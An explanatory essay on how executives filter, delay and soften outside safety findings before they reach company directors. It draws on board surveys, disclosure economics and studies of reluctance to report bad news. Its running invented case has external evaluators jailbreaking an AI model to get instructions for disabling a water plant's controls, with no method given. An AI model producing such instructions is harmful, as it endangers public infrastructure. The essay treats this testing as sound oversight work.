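# How management filters and dilutes outside safety findings before they reach company directors

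## How directors learn about safety problems

A company's directors oversee its executives, but they get most of their information about the company from those same executives. This matters most when someone outside the company discovers a danger in it. An outside safety finding is a conclusion about a safety risk from someone the company does not employ, such as an inspector who finds that a pipeline is corroding or a consultant who finds that a factory's alarms do not work. These findings seldom go straight to directors, and instead go to staff and executives, who choose whether directors will see them, when, and in what form. Any such choice is filtering. If a finding reaches directors with its severity, evidence or caveats weakened, the filtering is also dilution.

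Managers in heavy industry, banking and medicine have long filtered and diluted outside safety findings before they reach directors, and the same problem now arises at companies that build artificial intelligence. These companies let independent bodies, called external evaluators, test their AI models or safety practices. Former directors of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have said they received inaccurate information about the company's safety processes before they dismissed its chief executive in November 2023.

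### What a board does

The board of directors is the highest legal authority in a public company. It hires and fires the chief executive, sets the chief executive's pay, approves or rejects major strategic decisions and advises the top managers, as the management scholar Steven Boivie explained in Carrier Management's *How effective is a board of directors at overseeing company executives?* (2016). In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, courts also expect directors to set up a reporting system for central risks. Management, meaning the chief executive and the other executives, runs the company day to day. The chief executive often sits on the board too, but most directors of a large listed company serve part-time and have other jobs or board seats.

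A typical American board has about ten members and meets eight times a year. *Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026) found that both figures have barely changed in two decades, while boards must cover more subjects than before. *The state of board effectiveness in 2025* (Pantelides) puts a director's work at 1.5 to 3.5 days a month for each board.

Boards hand some of this work to committees, small groups of directors who study a subject more closely and report back. Large American companies typically have three required committees: an audit committee for accounts, internal controls, risk and compliance; a compensation committee for executive pay; and a governance committee for the board's own membership and procedures. None of the three is the standard committee for safety. Some boards create a committee for a particular risk, but Shapira and colleagues found technology committees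 at only 14.9% of S&P 500 companies and cybersecurity committees at 2.4%. When a finding goes to a committee, the other directors may hear of it only through a further retelling, the chair's report.

Before each meeting, directors receive the board pack, a set of papers and slides. They neither write it nor directly manage the people who do, according to *Board Packs* (2024), a study by the board-software firm Board Intelligence and NACD, the American directors' association. Executives and their staff draft the papers, and the corporate secretary, who organises the board's business, edits and assembles them. Morrison's *Directors Want Less Volume, More Insight* (2026) reports that the secretary's team contributes directly to the materials at 71% of organisations. The secretary also prepares the agenda at 59% of organisations, according to Governance Intelligence's *Directors are drowning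 in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* (2026). One secretary told the researchers that nothing reached the agenda any other way.

### The route of one finding

In an invented case, an external evaluator spends ten days testing an AI model that a company plans to release in six weeks. In 12 of 100 attempts, the testers get round the model's safeguards and obtain usable instructions for disabling a water plant's control system. The company supplies a fix, and on the last day the testers try again and succeed in 4 of 50 attempts. They write that they had no time for more sophisticated methods, that the true rates are therefore probably higher, and that the company should not release the model before a longer test.

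The outside evaluators send their draft to a contact at the company, often the person who arranged the work, who checks it for errors and confidential material. If the contract includes a redaction right, the company can also remove passages before anyone else sees the report. Here the draft includes transcripts with working attack instructions, which are dangerous to circulate, so the contact has a legitimate reason to remove them. Once they are removed, later readers can no longer judge for themselves how usable the instructions were. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers commit not to interfere with or suppress the findings of outside organisations. Such a commitment would presumably let the company remove the transcripts, but not the conclusion based on them.

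The findings go next to the team that built the safeguards. Unlike the testers, its engineers know that the released product will have an additional filter that the test version lacked. They may reasonably want a week to reproduce the attacks before anyone raises an alarm, since evaluators make mistakes too. But they are also judging their own work. They attach a note that the testers used an early version and that the fix has "reduced successful attacks by a third". The measured success rate did fall by a third, from 12% to 8%, but with so few attempts the drop could easily be chance, and the testers thought both rates were underestimates.

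An executive reads the note alongside everything else that came in that week. Campos and colleagues want every risk to have a named owner responsible for managing it, and the owner of this risk would be a natural person to receive the note. Somebody has to decide which problems the operating teams can handle and which to escalate to someone with more authority. This executive escalates the problem in two sentences, saying that outside testers found a weakness, which the team has cut by a third, and that a further filter will be ready by the release date. The executive leaves out the advice to wait for a longer test, believing that the filter has dealt with the problem, although nobody has tested the filter.

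The item now reaches the lawyers and the chief executive. ACC Docket's *The Practitioner's Guide to Building Efficient Board and Committee Processes* describes running the board's procedures as a job for the general counsel (the company's chief lawyer), the corporate secretary or both. Lawyers have good reason to care about wording, because a board paper can turn up in a lawsuit years later and a careless phrase may concede more than the evidence supports. They change "safeguards failed" to "testers identified areas for improvement". They might instead advise the executive to brief the board orally, which would leave directors with no text to reread. The chief executive decides how much of the meeting to give the subject, which competes for time with a financing round and a rival's launch.

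The company secretary then fits the finding into the board pack. One practitioner quoted by Morrison requires a one- or two-page executive summary for most topics. Governance Intelligence reports that more than half of organisations set the agenda at least four weeks before a meeting. In those organisations, a finding that arrives three weeks before the meeting has to replace another item or wait. In the invented case, the finding becomes one row in a table of risks: "External testing complete. Safeguards strengthened. Residual risk: medium."

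At the meeting, the board spends perhaps 21 minutes on the release, which is Pantelides's average for an agenda item at companies with a turnover above £100 million. A director could still learn the original advice by asking what the testers had recommended, but the row in the table gives nobody a reason to ask. The directors approve the release without learning that the evaluator had advised against it, and everyone who handled the finding on its way to the board could defend what they did.

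### When filtering does harm

Management can withhold, delay, summarise or rewrite a finding, and often does several of these at once. Withholding means that directors don't receive the finding, or an important part of it, as happened with the advice to wait. Delay means that they receive it later than necessary, which matters most if they make the relevant decision in the meantime. Summarising requires someone to choose what to keep. Rewriting changes the finding's wording, severity rating or framing.

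None of these requires bad intent, and the result rarely shows whether there was any. For example, the governance institute Hawkamah, in *Is Your Board Pack Helping the Board Govern?*, tells boards to treat chronically late papers as a red flag and offers three explanations: weak reporting processes, too few staff, and "deliberate compression of scrutiny". In the surveys that Pantelides draws on, 20% of respondents rarely or never received the pack on time, but that figure doesn't show how many of them had managers who wanted it to be late.

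Some filtering is unavoidable. Directors of the largest companies receive nearly 600 pages a month, including committee papers, and Pantelides estimates that a director reads at most 30 pages of such material an hour. Reading everything would therefore take about twenty hours, but directors spend three or four hours on each pack. At half of the organisations in the research that Morrison describes, directors had complained that the materials were too long, and one director told Board Intelligence and NACD, "We need management to summarize the high-level story". Board Intelligence took part in all of this research and sells software for writing board papers, so it has a commercial interest in the complaint. But Shapira and colleagues heard much the same in their own interviews, including an account of 800 pages before each meeting at one of the smaller S&P 500 companies.

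Sending directors everything would not solve the problem, because they may never see a finding that is hundreds of pages into the board papers. Shapira and colleagues argue that overload makes it easier for managers who dislike scrutiny to hide damaging information. More often, managers overload the board out of caution, including whatever it might conceivably need. A participant in the research for Board Intelligence's *Effective board reporting* (2026) called this habit "saturation bombing".

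Someone has to select what directors read. A workable way to tell whether the selection is harmful is to ask whether directors would have decided differently had they read the original report. Leaving out the attack transcripts easily passes this test, provided directors still learn how often the testers succeeded and what they advised. Reducing the report to a row in the risk table fails it if directors who had read the full report would have postponed the release.

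In this test, "decided" has to cover small decisions, such as asking for the full report, inviting the evaluator to the meeting or ordering another safety test. Directors who would have done any of these have lost something, even if they would still have approved the release. The test also has to compare the original with what directors finally received, because five edits can each look harmless but together remove the warning. The answer is always a judgement about something that did not happen, and an executive may sincerely believe before an accident that the directors would not have acted, although nearly everyone believes afterwards that they would have. Directors cannot apply the test unaided, because they would need the original to know what is missing from their version.

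### How far boards depend on management

Directors know that they depend on management for information. In a survey by the accounting firm EY, 72% of them placed the quality and flow of information from management among the top three influences on a board's effectiveness. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Boards Can Be Better* notes that nominally independent directors often rely on management for information about management's own performance. Pantelides reports that 42% of directors thought management was not upfront enough about bad news in its papers. In a survey that the law firm Cooley summarises in *Board Effectiveness Requires Shared Accountability With Management*, 32% of executives named greater transparency about risks and challenges as a way management could help its board. All of this evidence is opinion, and none of it measures how many findings failed to reach directors.

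Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) used more direct evidence of what boards do in *What do Boards Really Do?* They obtained complete, uncensored minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. The minutes covered one year at each company between 2007 and 2009 and recorded 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. Schwartz-Ziv coded all 2,459 decisions and updates by hand. They wanted to check the assumptions behind economists' formal models of boards.

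Averaged across the companies, boards asked for further information or an update on 8% of the issues before them, with a range from 1% at one company to 21% at another. Boards rejected the chief executive's proposal, fully or in part, in 2.5% of cases. (The abstract of the 2011 version gives 3.3%, but that is the share of votes that were not unanimous. The journal version, *What do boards really do?* (2013), gives the correct figure.) Management gave the board more than one option only 1% of the time. Even so, in 63% of meetings the directors asked for information, took some initiative of their own or departed from the chief executive's proposal at least once.

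Two boards in the study had to approve expensive early-retirement plans. At one company, the chief executive gave a total cost without the assumptions behind it, and the board agreed almost at once. At the other, the chief executive supplied a detailed breakdown. The directors asked which employees would qualify and what kinds of staff would replace them, and put off their approval until the next meeting. In this one pair of cases, the directors who received more information also asked for more. At another company in the sample, operating figures grew so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them to the board, and the directors took many months to ease the chief executive out. Those directors could notice that the figures were missing because they had received them before, but they would have had no such cue if a one-off report from an outside evaluator had never reached them.

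State-controlled companies in one small country are an imperfect guide to boards elsewhere. Ministers chose these directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting, and Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active. The minutes also omit what people said outside the meetings, so the researchers could not tell how often directors got the information they requested. The 8% figure is ambiguous too, since directors may ask few questions because the papers are good or because they do not know what to ask. Alice Perkins formerly chaired Britain's Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted branch managers by relying on a faulty computer system. In testimony that Pantelides quotes, she told a public inquiry that she lacked the instincts on IT that she had on familiar subjects.

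In *Are boards designed to fail?*, Boivie, Bednar and colleagues (2016) reviewed research on why board monitoring fails and asked whether even qualified, motivated directors could monitor a large company continuously. They treat a board as a group that has to obtain, process and share information, and derive ten barriers from this model, which IEDP's *Barriers to Corporate Governance* sets out. Three concern the individual director, whose other work may be demanding, complex or too unlike the company's business. Five concern the group: its size, how rarely it meets, differences of background that hinder communication, habits of deference, and the power of the chief executive. The other two are the company's size and complexity. For an outside safety finding, the chief executive's power probably matters most, since a powerful chief executive can control the agenda and influence who sits on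 the board. Deference then makes directors less likely to ask about what has been left out.

In passages that Conversable Economist's *Corporate Boards Stop Expecting the Impossible* (2016) reproduces, the reviewers are "pessimistic" about boards' continuous monitoring of companies and suggest that some companies may be "too big to monitor". They think better of boards at giving advice and at dealing with what they call punctuated events, such as a merger or the replacement of a chief executive. A grave safety finding could well be such an event, and ten capable directors might reach a sound decision on it in an afternoon, but only if somebody tells them about it.

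## Why executives hold back bad news

The executive in the invented case left out the testers' advice in good faith. Other executives leave out bad news because they would lose something by telling directors, such as a launch date, a bonus or a job. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied this motive with mathematical models in which one person knows something and another has to act on it. The models cover only deliberate choices, but people can also weaken findings without meaning to.

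### Better advice, less control

A board both advises and monitors the chief executive. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) models the conflict between these two jobs. In the model, chief executives like advice because it makes the company more valuable and leaves the decision with them. They dislike monitoring, which here means that directors impose their own choice of project. Directors do both jobs better when they have more information, and they depend on the chief executive for it. A chief executive who informs the board therefore gets better advice, but also makes it easier for directors to take over the decision.

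In the model, shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The chief executive then learns something about the company's options and decides whether to share it with the directors. Next, the directors decide how hard to monitor. They make the decision themselves if the monitoring succeeds; otherwise they advise the chief executive, who decides. More independent boards monitor harder, because inside directors' careers depend on the chief executive they would be opposing.

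As an example with invented numbers, suppose an outside evaluator has found a weakness in an AI model. Informed advice from the board on how to handle it is worth 20 points to the chief executive, and losing control of the release decision is worth −50. A friendly board would take over the decision 5% of the time if it didn't know about the weakness and 15% of the time if it did. Telling this board is worth 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5 points, while silence is worth −0.05 × 50 = −2.5, so the chief executive tells it.

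A tougher board would overrule the chief executive 10% of the time if it heard nothing and 50% of the time if it knew about the weakness. Telling this board gives the chief executive an average of 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 50 = −15 points, while silence gives −5, so the chief executive keeps quiet. The friendly board overrules the chief executive more often than the tougher one, 15% of the time against 10%, because only the friendly board knows about the weakness.

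Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders sometimes do better with a friendlier board. They also consider the system in several European countries, where one board manages the company and another supervises it. If different people advise and monitor, the chief executive can ask for advice without helping the monitors.

Adams and Ferreira doubt that punishing chief executives who keep quiet would work, since part-time directors may not know what information they need. Chief executives also sometimes have nothing to report, so a board that punished silence would often punish people who had hidden nothing.

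In *How CEO-Friendly Should Boards With Limited Attention Be?*, Gregor and Michaeli (2021) reached the opposite conclusion about tough boards by changing one assumption. The chief executive in Adams and Ferreira's model already has the information, but Gregor and Michaeli point out that chief executives often decide what to find out. In their model, a project may be good for shareholders, somewhat bad or very bad, and the chief executive wants to go ahead unless it is very bad. The chief executive designs a report on the project, and directors read it and can spend time learning more before they vote. The report that best serves the chief executive reliably identifies the very bad projects but groups some of the somewhat bad ones with the good.

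In a simplified example where directors do no research of their own, 50 of 100 proposed releases are safe, 30 are moderately dangerous and 20 are very dangerous. Directors approve a release only if it is at least 80% likely to be safe. The chief executive can commission a test that passes all 50 safe releases and 12 of the moderately dangerous ones and still meet that threshold, because 50 out of 62 is just over 80%. If directors required 90%, the test could pass only five dangerous releases, so a stricter board would get a more informative test.

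When directors can also investigate for themselves, the chief executive has to make the report even more precise, so that investigating isn't worth their time. Directors in the model therefore never look beyond the report. Real boards come close to this, although the Israeli directors did sometimes ask for more information.

Gregor and Michaeli's assumptions fit better when management commissions a safety test and the board is sure to see the result, while Adams and Ferreira's fit better when management already holds a finding that no director is expecting. So a tougher board might get better tests when it knows about them in advance, but still hear less about findings that reach management in other ways. Neither paper measured what real boards were told. Gregor and Michaeli note that corporate investment fell after regulations changed how closely boards could be tied to management, which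 fits their model. But more independent directors might have rejected more projects even if the reports they received were no better than before.

### Why warnings become vague

A chief executive who does report bad news to the board can still choose how precise to be. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when an informed adviser wants something slightly different from the decision-maker, the adviser reveals only a range in which the truth lies. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives this for a simple case in which the adviser always wants a higher response than the decision-maker does. The same reasoning applies in the opposite direction to an executive who wants a weaker response to a safety risk than the board does.

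Suppose a risk is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Directors choose a response on the same scale, where 0.3 might be an extra week of testing and 0.9 the cancellation of a release. They want the response to equal the risk. The executive knows the exact risk and wants a response 0.1 lower. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wants. Directors know about the 0.1 gap but not the risk. The executive can tell them anything without penalty, and they cannot check it. Economists call such messages "cheap talk".

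Complete honesty cannot last under these conditions. If directors believed every number they heard, an executive who found a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5 and get exactly the response the executive wanted. Directors can foresee this, so they would not take the number at face value.

A vaguer message can still be believable. Suppose the executive reports only whether the risk is "low" or "high", and the cut between them is at c. Directors who hear "low" know that the risk is somewhere between 0 and c, so they choose the midpoint, c/2. If they hear "high", they choose the midpoint between c and 1, which is (c + 1)/2. An executive who finds a risk of exactly c must be indifferent between the two messages. Otherwise, executives with risks just to one side of the cut would send the wrong one. This executive's ideal response, c − 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the directors' two responses:

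c − 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (c + 1)/2] = c/2 + 0.25

Solving this puts the cut at c = 0.7. Directors respond to "low" with 0.35 and to "high" with 0.85. The halfway point is 0.6, which is the response an executive with a risk of 0.7 wants. "Low" therefore has to cover more than twice as much of the scale as "high". If the cut were at 0.5, an executive with a risk of 0.55 would prefer to call it low, and directors would stop believing the message.

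The executive cannot credibly add a "medium" message. At any cut, the range below must be longer than the range above by four times the gap, or 0.4 here. With two messages, the ranges are 0.7 and 0.3 long. With three, if the top range had length d, the middle one would have length d + 0.4 and the bottom one d + 0.8. Even if d were zero, the three ranges would add up to 1.2, but the whole scale is only 1 long. A third message is possible only if the gap is below 1/12, or about 0.083.

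If the gap is b, the cut between the two messages is at 0.5 + 2b. When b reaches 0.25, the cut reaches 1 and no room remains for "high". Directors then can't believe anything the executive tells them, so they ignore it and always choose 0.5. They therefore learn as little from an executive who wants a response only a quarter of the scale weaker than they do as from one who wants no response at all.

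With a gap of 0.1, directors respond to a risk of 0.65 exactly as they would to one of 0.05. The executive calls both risks "low", which is not a lie because directors know that "low" covers everything up to 0.7. Even this crude message reduces directors' average loss to 0.031, from 0.083 if they had heard nothing. The executive's average loss is 0.041, but it would be only 0.010 if directors always knew the exact risk, because their response would then differ from the executive's ideal by just 0.1 each time. The executive would therefore gain from being able to promise complete honesty, but directors would have no reason to believe the promise.

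This gives one explanation for entries such as "Residual risk: medium", although a coarse rating may also just save space. Sobel and Crawford proved that messages take the form of ranges under much more general assumptions. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, and the theorem stands. It is harder to apply to boards, because real directors may not know how far the chief executive's aims differ from theirs, and so could take a vague reassurance more literally than the model allows. Unlike the directors in the model, they can also sometimes check what they are told, because an outside evaluator usually leaves a written report.

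### When silence works

Management can keep an evaluator's report from the board, but would find it much harder to forge one. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* credits two 1981 papers with starting the theory of information that people can withhold but not falsify. Grossman and Milgrom, who each wrote one of them, found that withholding such information fails if everyone knows it exists.

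Suppose reports on a product score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with every score equally likely, and executives want directors to think as well of the product as possible. Directors know that a report exists, and at first executives show them only reports that score above 0.5. Directors who see nothing therefore assume the average withheld score, 0.25. An executive whose report scores 0.4 now does better to show it. Once every executive with a score above 0.25 does the same, directors who see nothing assume 0.125, and executives with scores between 0.125 and 0.25 want to show their reports too. Wherever the cut-off lies, the best withheld report is better than the average one, so some executive always gains by showing a report. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends with directors seeing every report, although no rule requires it.

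Unravelling stops early if showing a report harms the executive. Jovanovic and Verrecchia developed this version in the early 1980s, and Smith sets it out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Suppose disclosure leaves the executive 0.1 worse off on the same scale, perhaps because a frank document could be used in a lawsuit. An executive at the cut-off, T, gets T − 0.1 by showing the report and T/2 by withholding it. These are equal when T = 0.2, so executives withhold the worst fifth of reports even though directors know a report exists.

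Executives can also keep quiet about a bad safety finding if directors don't know whether there is a report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as an earnings forecast, that would change the company's share price but not its future earnings. One of the answers was that investors may be unable to tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has nothing to disclose.

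Let q be the probability that a report exists, and suppose executives withhold every report that scores below T. Directors who see nothing have two possibilities to weigh. With probability 1 − q there is no report, and the product is average, at 0.5. With probability q × T there is a report and the executive is withholding it, in which case its average score is T/2. The directors' estimate is the weighted average of the two. At the cut-off, the executive must do equally well by showing the report and by withholding it, so the estimate must equal T:

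[(1 − q) × 0.5 + qT × T/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + qT] = T

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives qT² + 2(1 − q)T − (1 − q) = 0. If q = 0.5, this becomes T² + 2T − 1 = 0, and T is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. If q = 0.9, it becomes 9T² + 2T − 1 = 0, and T is about 0.24.

| Chance that a report exists | Reports that executives withhold | Share of silences that hide a report |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | worst 41% | 29% |
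| 90% | worst 24% | 68% |
| 99% | worst 9% | 90% |

If there is a 90% chance that a report exists, directors who see nothing should suspect that one is being withheld, and they would be right about two times in three. But they still treat silence as a score of 0.24, which is generous to an executive whose report scores 0.02. It is also unfair to executives who have no report, whose products deserve 0.5 on average. Raising the chance that a report exists from 50% to 90% doesn't reduce the total number of withheld reports, because there are more reports to withhold.

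Directors in the invented case knew that external testing had taken place, so they could have expected a report, but they did not know whether the testers had advised on the release date. Many test reports contain no such advice, so its absence from the board pack did not look suspicious. The same reasoning applies to each part of a report as well as to the whole, because directors who know that a document exists may still not know what it would normally contain.

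Both versions assume that directors draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which people often did not. One participant held private information and could disclose it to another, who then acted. The informed participants disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and on average they accurately predicted how the others would react. Many of the others were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback. Directors seldom get such feedback, because they rarely learn what was withheld from them.

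### Evidence from company announcements

The best-known evidence that managers hold back bad news concerns investors rather than directors. Because researchers cannot observe what managers withhold, Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, looked for indirect evidence in share prices. They reasoned that if managers release good news at once but store up bad news until it passes some threshold, each bad announcement will contain more news than each good one and should move share prices more. They studied changes in dividends and managers' earnings forecasts, according to a review, NYCU's *The Effect of News*. Prices fell further on bad announcements than they rose on good ones, and Kothari and colleagues concluded that managers on average delay bad news.

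This evidence is indirect, because investors might react more strongly to bad news than to good news however promptly they receive it. According to the review, Kothari and colleagues ruled out four competing explanations, but their method assumes that investors interpret news rationally. American companies also choose whether to publish forecasts, so the companies in such studies may not be typical.

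In *How often do managers withhold information?*, Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic fitted a Dye-style model to companies' annual earnings forecasts. They estimated that something prevents managers from disclosing 35% of the time, and that managers who have information withhold it 17% of the time. Of every 100 managers, about 46 would therefore stay silent, 35 because they could not make a forecast and 11 because they withheld one. This matches the researchers' estimate that silent managers have information 24% of the time. In the simple example above, executives would withhold 37% of reports if there were a 65% chance that a report existed. The managers in this study withheld less than half that share, which suggests that the simple model leaves out some strong reasons to disclose.

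*Do managers really disclose bad news early?* (Iwasaki, Otomasa and colleagues, 2024) applied Kothari and colleagues' method to 18,053 Japanese earnings forecasts from 2009 to 2022. Share prices moved less after downward revisions than after upward ones, the reverse of the American result, and Iwasaki and colleagues concluded that Japanese managers disclose bad news early. The Tokyo Stock Exchange in effect requires listed companies to forecast the coming year's results, and almost all do. They must also publish a revision if they expect sales to differ from the forecast by 10% or more, or earnings by 30% or more. Investors therefore know that a forecast exists and when to expect an update, which should make it hard for managers to stay silent. Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, though, so the comparison doesn't prove that the disclosure rules caused the difference.

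Regulation Fair Disclosure, a weaker American rule, had less certain effects. It stops companies from giving important news to favoured investors before everyone else. Kothari and colleagues found that the gap between reactions to good and bad news narrowed after it took effect. But managers had also begun to forecast ranges instead of single figures around then. The University of Georgia's *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news* reports that earlier studies overstated the rule's effect by ignoring this change, and that managers still delayed bad news.

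Iwasaki and colleagues explain that managers who delay bad news often hope later good news will offset it. A manager with a safety problem can similarly hope that engineers will fix it before the next board meeting. That manager may also be able to wait longer, because poor sales show up in the results a company must eventually publish, while a weakness in a safeguard may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it. This is a reason to expect more delay with safety findings than with earnings, although none of these studies tested it.

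Executives could be more or less willing to share bad news with directors than with investors. Hiding a report from directors is riskier because they can demand documents and question the people who wrote them, but telling directors is also riskier because they can dismiss the chief executive or stop a release.

### Fear of being caught, and the need for help

Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and do so more than models of voluntary disclosure can explain. Several American studies reviewed by Iwasaki and colleagues attribute this to fear of lawsuits and concern for reputation. A manager known for frankness may also find it easier to reassure people later.

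Adding a penalty to the example of the hidden report shows how far this fear can reduce withholding. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a report exists, and an executive who withholds one has a 20% chance of being caught and losing 0.5 on the favourability scale. The expected penalty is 0.1, and it cuts the share of reports withheld from 41% to 32%. Getting executives to show even the worst report would take an expected penalty of 0.5, because if nobody withheld anything, directors would treat silence like an average report. With a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty itself would have to be 2.5, or two and a half times the difference between the worst possible report and the best.

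A legal duty to disclose important information doesn't stop companies from deciding whether to comply. In Dye's (2013) model, they weigh the cost of complying against the damages they might pay and the chance of being caught.

Executives are probably also more likely to be caught hiding a more dangerous fault, because it is more likely to cause an accident, and investigators read old reports after accidents. If the expected penalty for hiding a report rises steeply enough with the danger, executives will show directors the good reports and the worst ones, and withhold those in between. Directors might then not hear about a pipeline that has been corroding for years until it is about to burst.

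Executives may also tell the board bad news because they need its help. A serious problem can require money or a change of strategy that only directors can approve, and a chief executive who has told the board shares the blame with the directors if things go wrong. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the board's help is the chief executive's reason to speak. In the numerical example, the chief executive kept quiet before the tough board because its advice was worth only 20 points. If its help were worth more than 40, the chief executive would tell it, despite the 50% chance of losing control. A chief executive is therefore more likely to tell a tough board about a fault that requires an expensive recall than about one that engineers expect to fix before the release, even if their fix later fails.

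## How findings weaken as they are summarised

A safety finding can weaken on its way to directors even if nobody who handles it gains by hiding it. People shorten what they pass on and tend to soften news they dislike giving.

### Conclusions without their evidence

One reason findings weaken is that people draw conclusions from evidence and then pass on only the conclusions. James March and Herbert Simon called this "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations* (1958), an influential early book on how organisations make decisions. Later readers usually can't check a conclusion, so they have to decide how far to trust the person who drew it. March and Simon argued that this gives a lot of influence to people in direct contact with the facts, because everyone else builds on their conclusions.

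In the invented case, the testers succeeded in 12 of 100 attempts before the fix and 4 of 50 after it. The 95% confidence intervals for the true success rate are about 6% to 20% before the fix and about 2% to 19% after it. Neither the engineers' note nor the board pack included these ranges, so later readers could not see how much they overlapped.

Uncertainty absorption does the most harm when a summary answers a different question from the one directors face. The engineers wanted to know whether their fix had helped, while the directors had to decide whether to release the model. The test results were relevant to both questions, but the engineers' conclusion was mainly about the fix.

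### How small losses multiply

The economists Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), and Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), studied government departments and pointed out that modest losses of information at each level of a hierarchy add up to a large one. If five layers of management each pass on 80% of the adverse content they receive, about 33% (0.8⁵) reaches the directors.

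| Share each layer passes on | After 3 layers | After 5 layers | After 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 70% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 48% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 21% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 1% |

In Downs's example, each official leaves out half of the information received, and less than 2% remains after six rounds. He thought some of this filtering was useful, because the people at the top could never have read everything. Oliver Williamson used the same multiplication in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) to explain why companies don't grow without limit. In his model, each layer carries out only part of what the layer above intends. A larger company needs more layers, so it loses more of its effort.

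Findings aren't lost evenly, although the calculation assumes they are. Directors could receive 80% of an evaluator's report and still miss the one sentence advising against release. In the invented case, that sentence was lost in a single step, when an executive left it out of a two-sentence summary.

If five managers in turn each cut 20% of the report they receive, about a third of the original reaches directors. This assumes that each manager cuts something new. If all five object only to the same technical appendix, the first removes it and the other four cut nothing, so directors receive 80% of the report. If each manager instead removes the most alarming passage left, the third that reaches directors may not include the warning.

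Readers can correct for some of this weakening. Downs noted that officials learn how their subordinates slant reports and adjust for it, so an executive who knows that a team always sounds cheerful may read "minor" as "moderate". This can correct a report's tone, but it can't supply facts the reader doesn't already know.

A second route to the board helps more. If a warning has a 33% chance of getting through one chain of managers, it has about a 55% chance of getting through at least one of two independent chains. That advantage disappears if both chains end with the same executive. All these percentages are illustrative, because the economists assumed a rate of loss rather than measuring one.

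### Reluctance to give bad news

Models of executives who hold back bad news assume that the executives have something to lose, but psychologists have found that people also hesitate to pass on bad news that has nothing to do with them. In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970), Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser had participants take a message asking another person to call home about either good or bad news. They were less willing to pass on the full message when the news was bad. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for "keeping mum about undesirable messages".

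In *The Reluctance to Transmit Bad News* (1987), Charles Bond and Evan Anderson tested one explanation for why people put off giving bad news. Participants had to tell a test-taker the result of an intelligence test. They took longer to report a failure than a success when the test-taker could see them, but not when they were out of sight. This suggests that people delay partly because of how they will look, and not only because giving bad news makes them uncomfortable. If so, an executive who would forward a finding unchanged by email may soften it when briefing the chief executive face to face.

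*Information Filtration in Organizations* (1974), by Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts, reports three laboratory experiments comparing what people send up, down and across a hierarchy. People reporting upwards favoured information that reflected well on them and held back unfavourable information, and they filtered more when they did not trust the person above them. But participants in a laboratory have no careers at stake and no colleagues to protect, so the size of the effect in these experiments is a poor guide to its size in a company.

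For *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting* (2007), Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace surveyed 56 software project managers, who said they had biased 60% of their status reports. They were twice as likely to make a project look better than they believed it was as to make it look worse, so about 40% of all reports were too optimistic and about 20% too pessimistic. Snow and colleagues found no significant difference in bias between high-risk and low-risk projects.

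Managers can also misjudge how a project is going before they bias their reports. Snow and colleagues modelled both errors together and estimated that only 10–15% of the biased reports were accurate. In these cases, a manager thought the project was healthier than it was but reported it as worse than they believed, and the two errors happened to cancel out.

The survey is small, relies on managers admitting to bias, and concerns software schedules rather than safety risks. It also covers only the first person in the reporting chain. If five layers each had an independent 40% chance of adding an optimistic slant, only 8% of findings would reach directors without one, although pessimistic slants would cancel some of the optimistic ones.

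### Colours, averages and slides

Some dilution comes from the format of board reports. Many companies colour risks red, amber or green in the board pack. Suppose the company in the invented case colours a risk green when the attack success rate is below 10%. The drop from 12% to 8% would then change the colour from amber to green. Directors who saw only the colour would think the problem was solved and not know how close the result was to the threshold.

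An average can hide a serious weakness even when every figure is correct. If the evaluators had tested ten dangerous tasks, with 50 attempts at each, and had succeeded in only 4 attempts, all on the water plant, the average success rate would be 0.8%. But an attacker who wants to disable a water plant would still succeed 8% of the time.

The best-known analysis of slides comes from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. During the shuttle's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers at Boeing, a NASA contractor, studied the possible damage while the shuttle was in orbit and presented their results on slides. The board devoted a page of its 2003 report to one of these slides, drawing on an analysis by Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of information.

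The slide's title said that test data indicated "conservatism" in predicting how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, meaning that the engineers' computer model had tended to predict more damage than the tests produced. This offered little reassurance, because the tests had used pieces of foam of about 3 cubic inches, while the piece that hit the wing was about 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times as large. The difference in size appeared only in the slide's last and least prominent lines. The slide also used forms of the word "significant" five times without making clear whether they meant a statistical result or a danger to the crew. The accident board thought a senior manager could easily read it and "not realize that it addresses a life-threatening situation".

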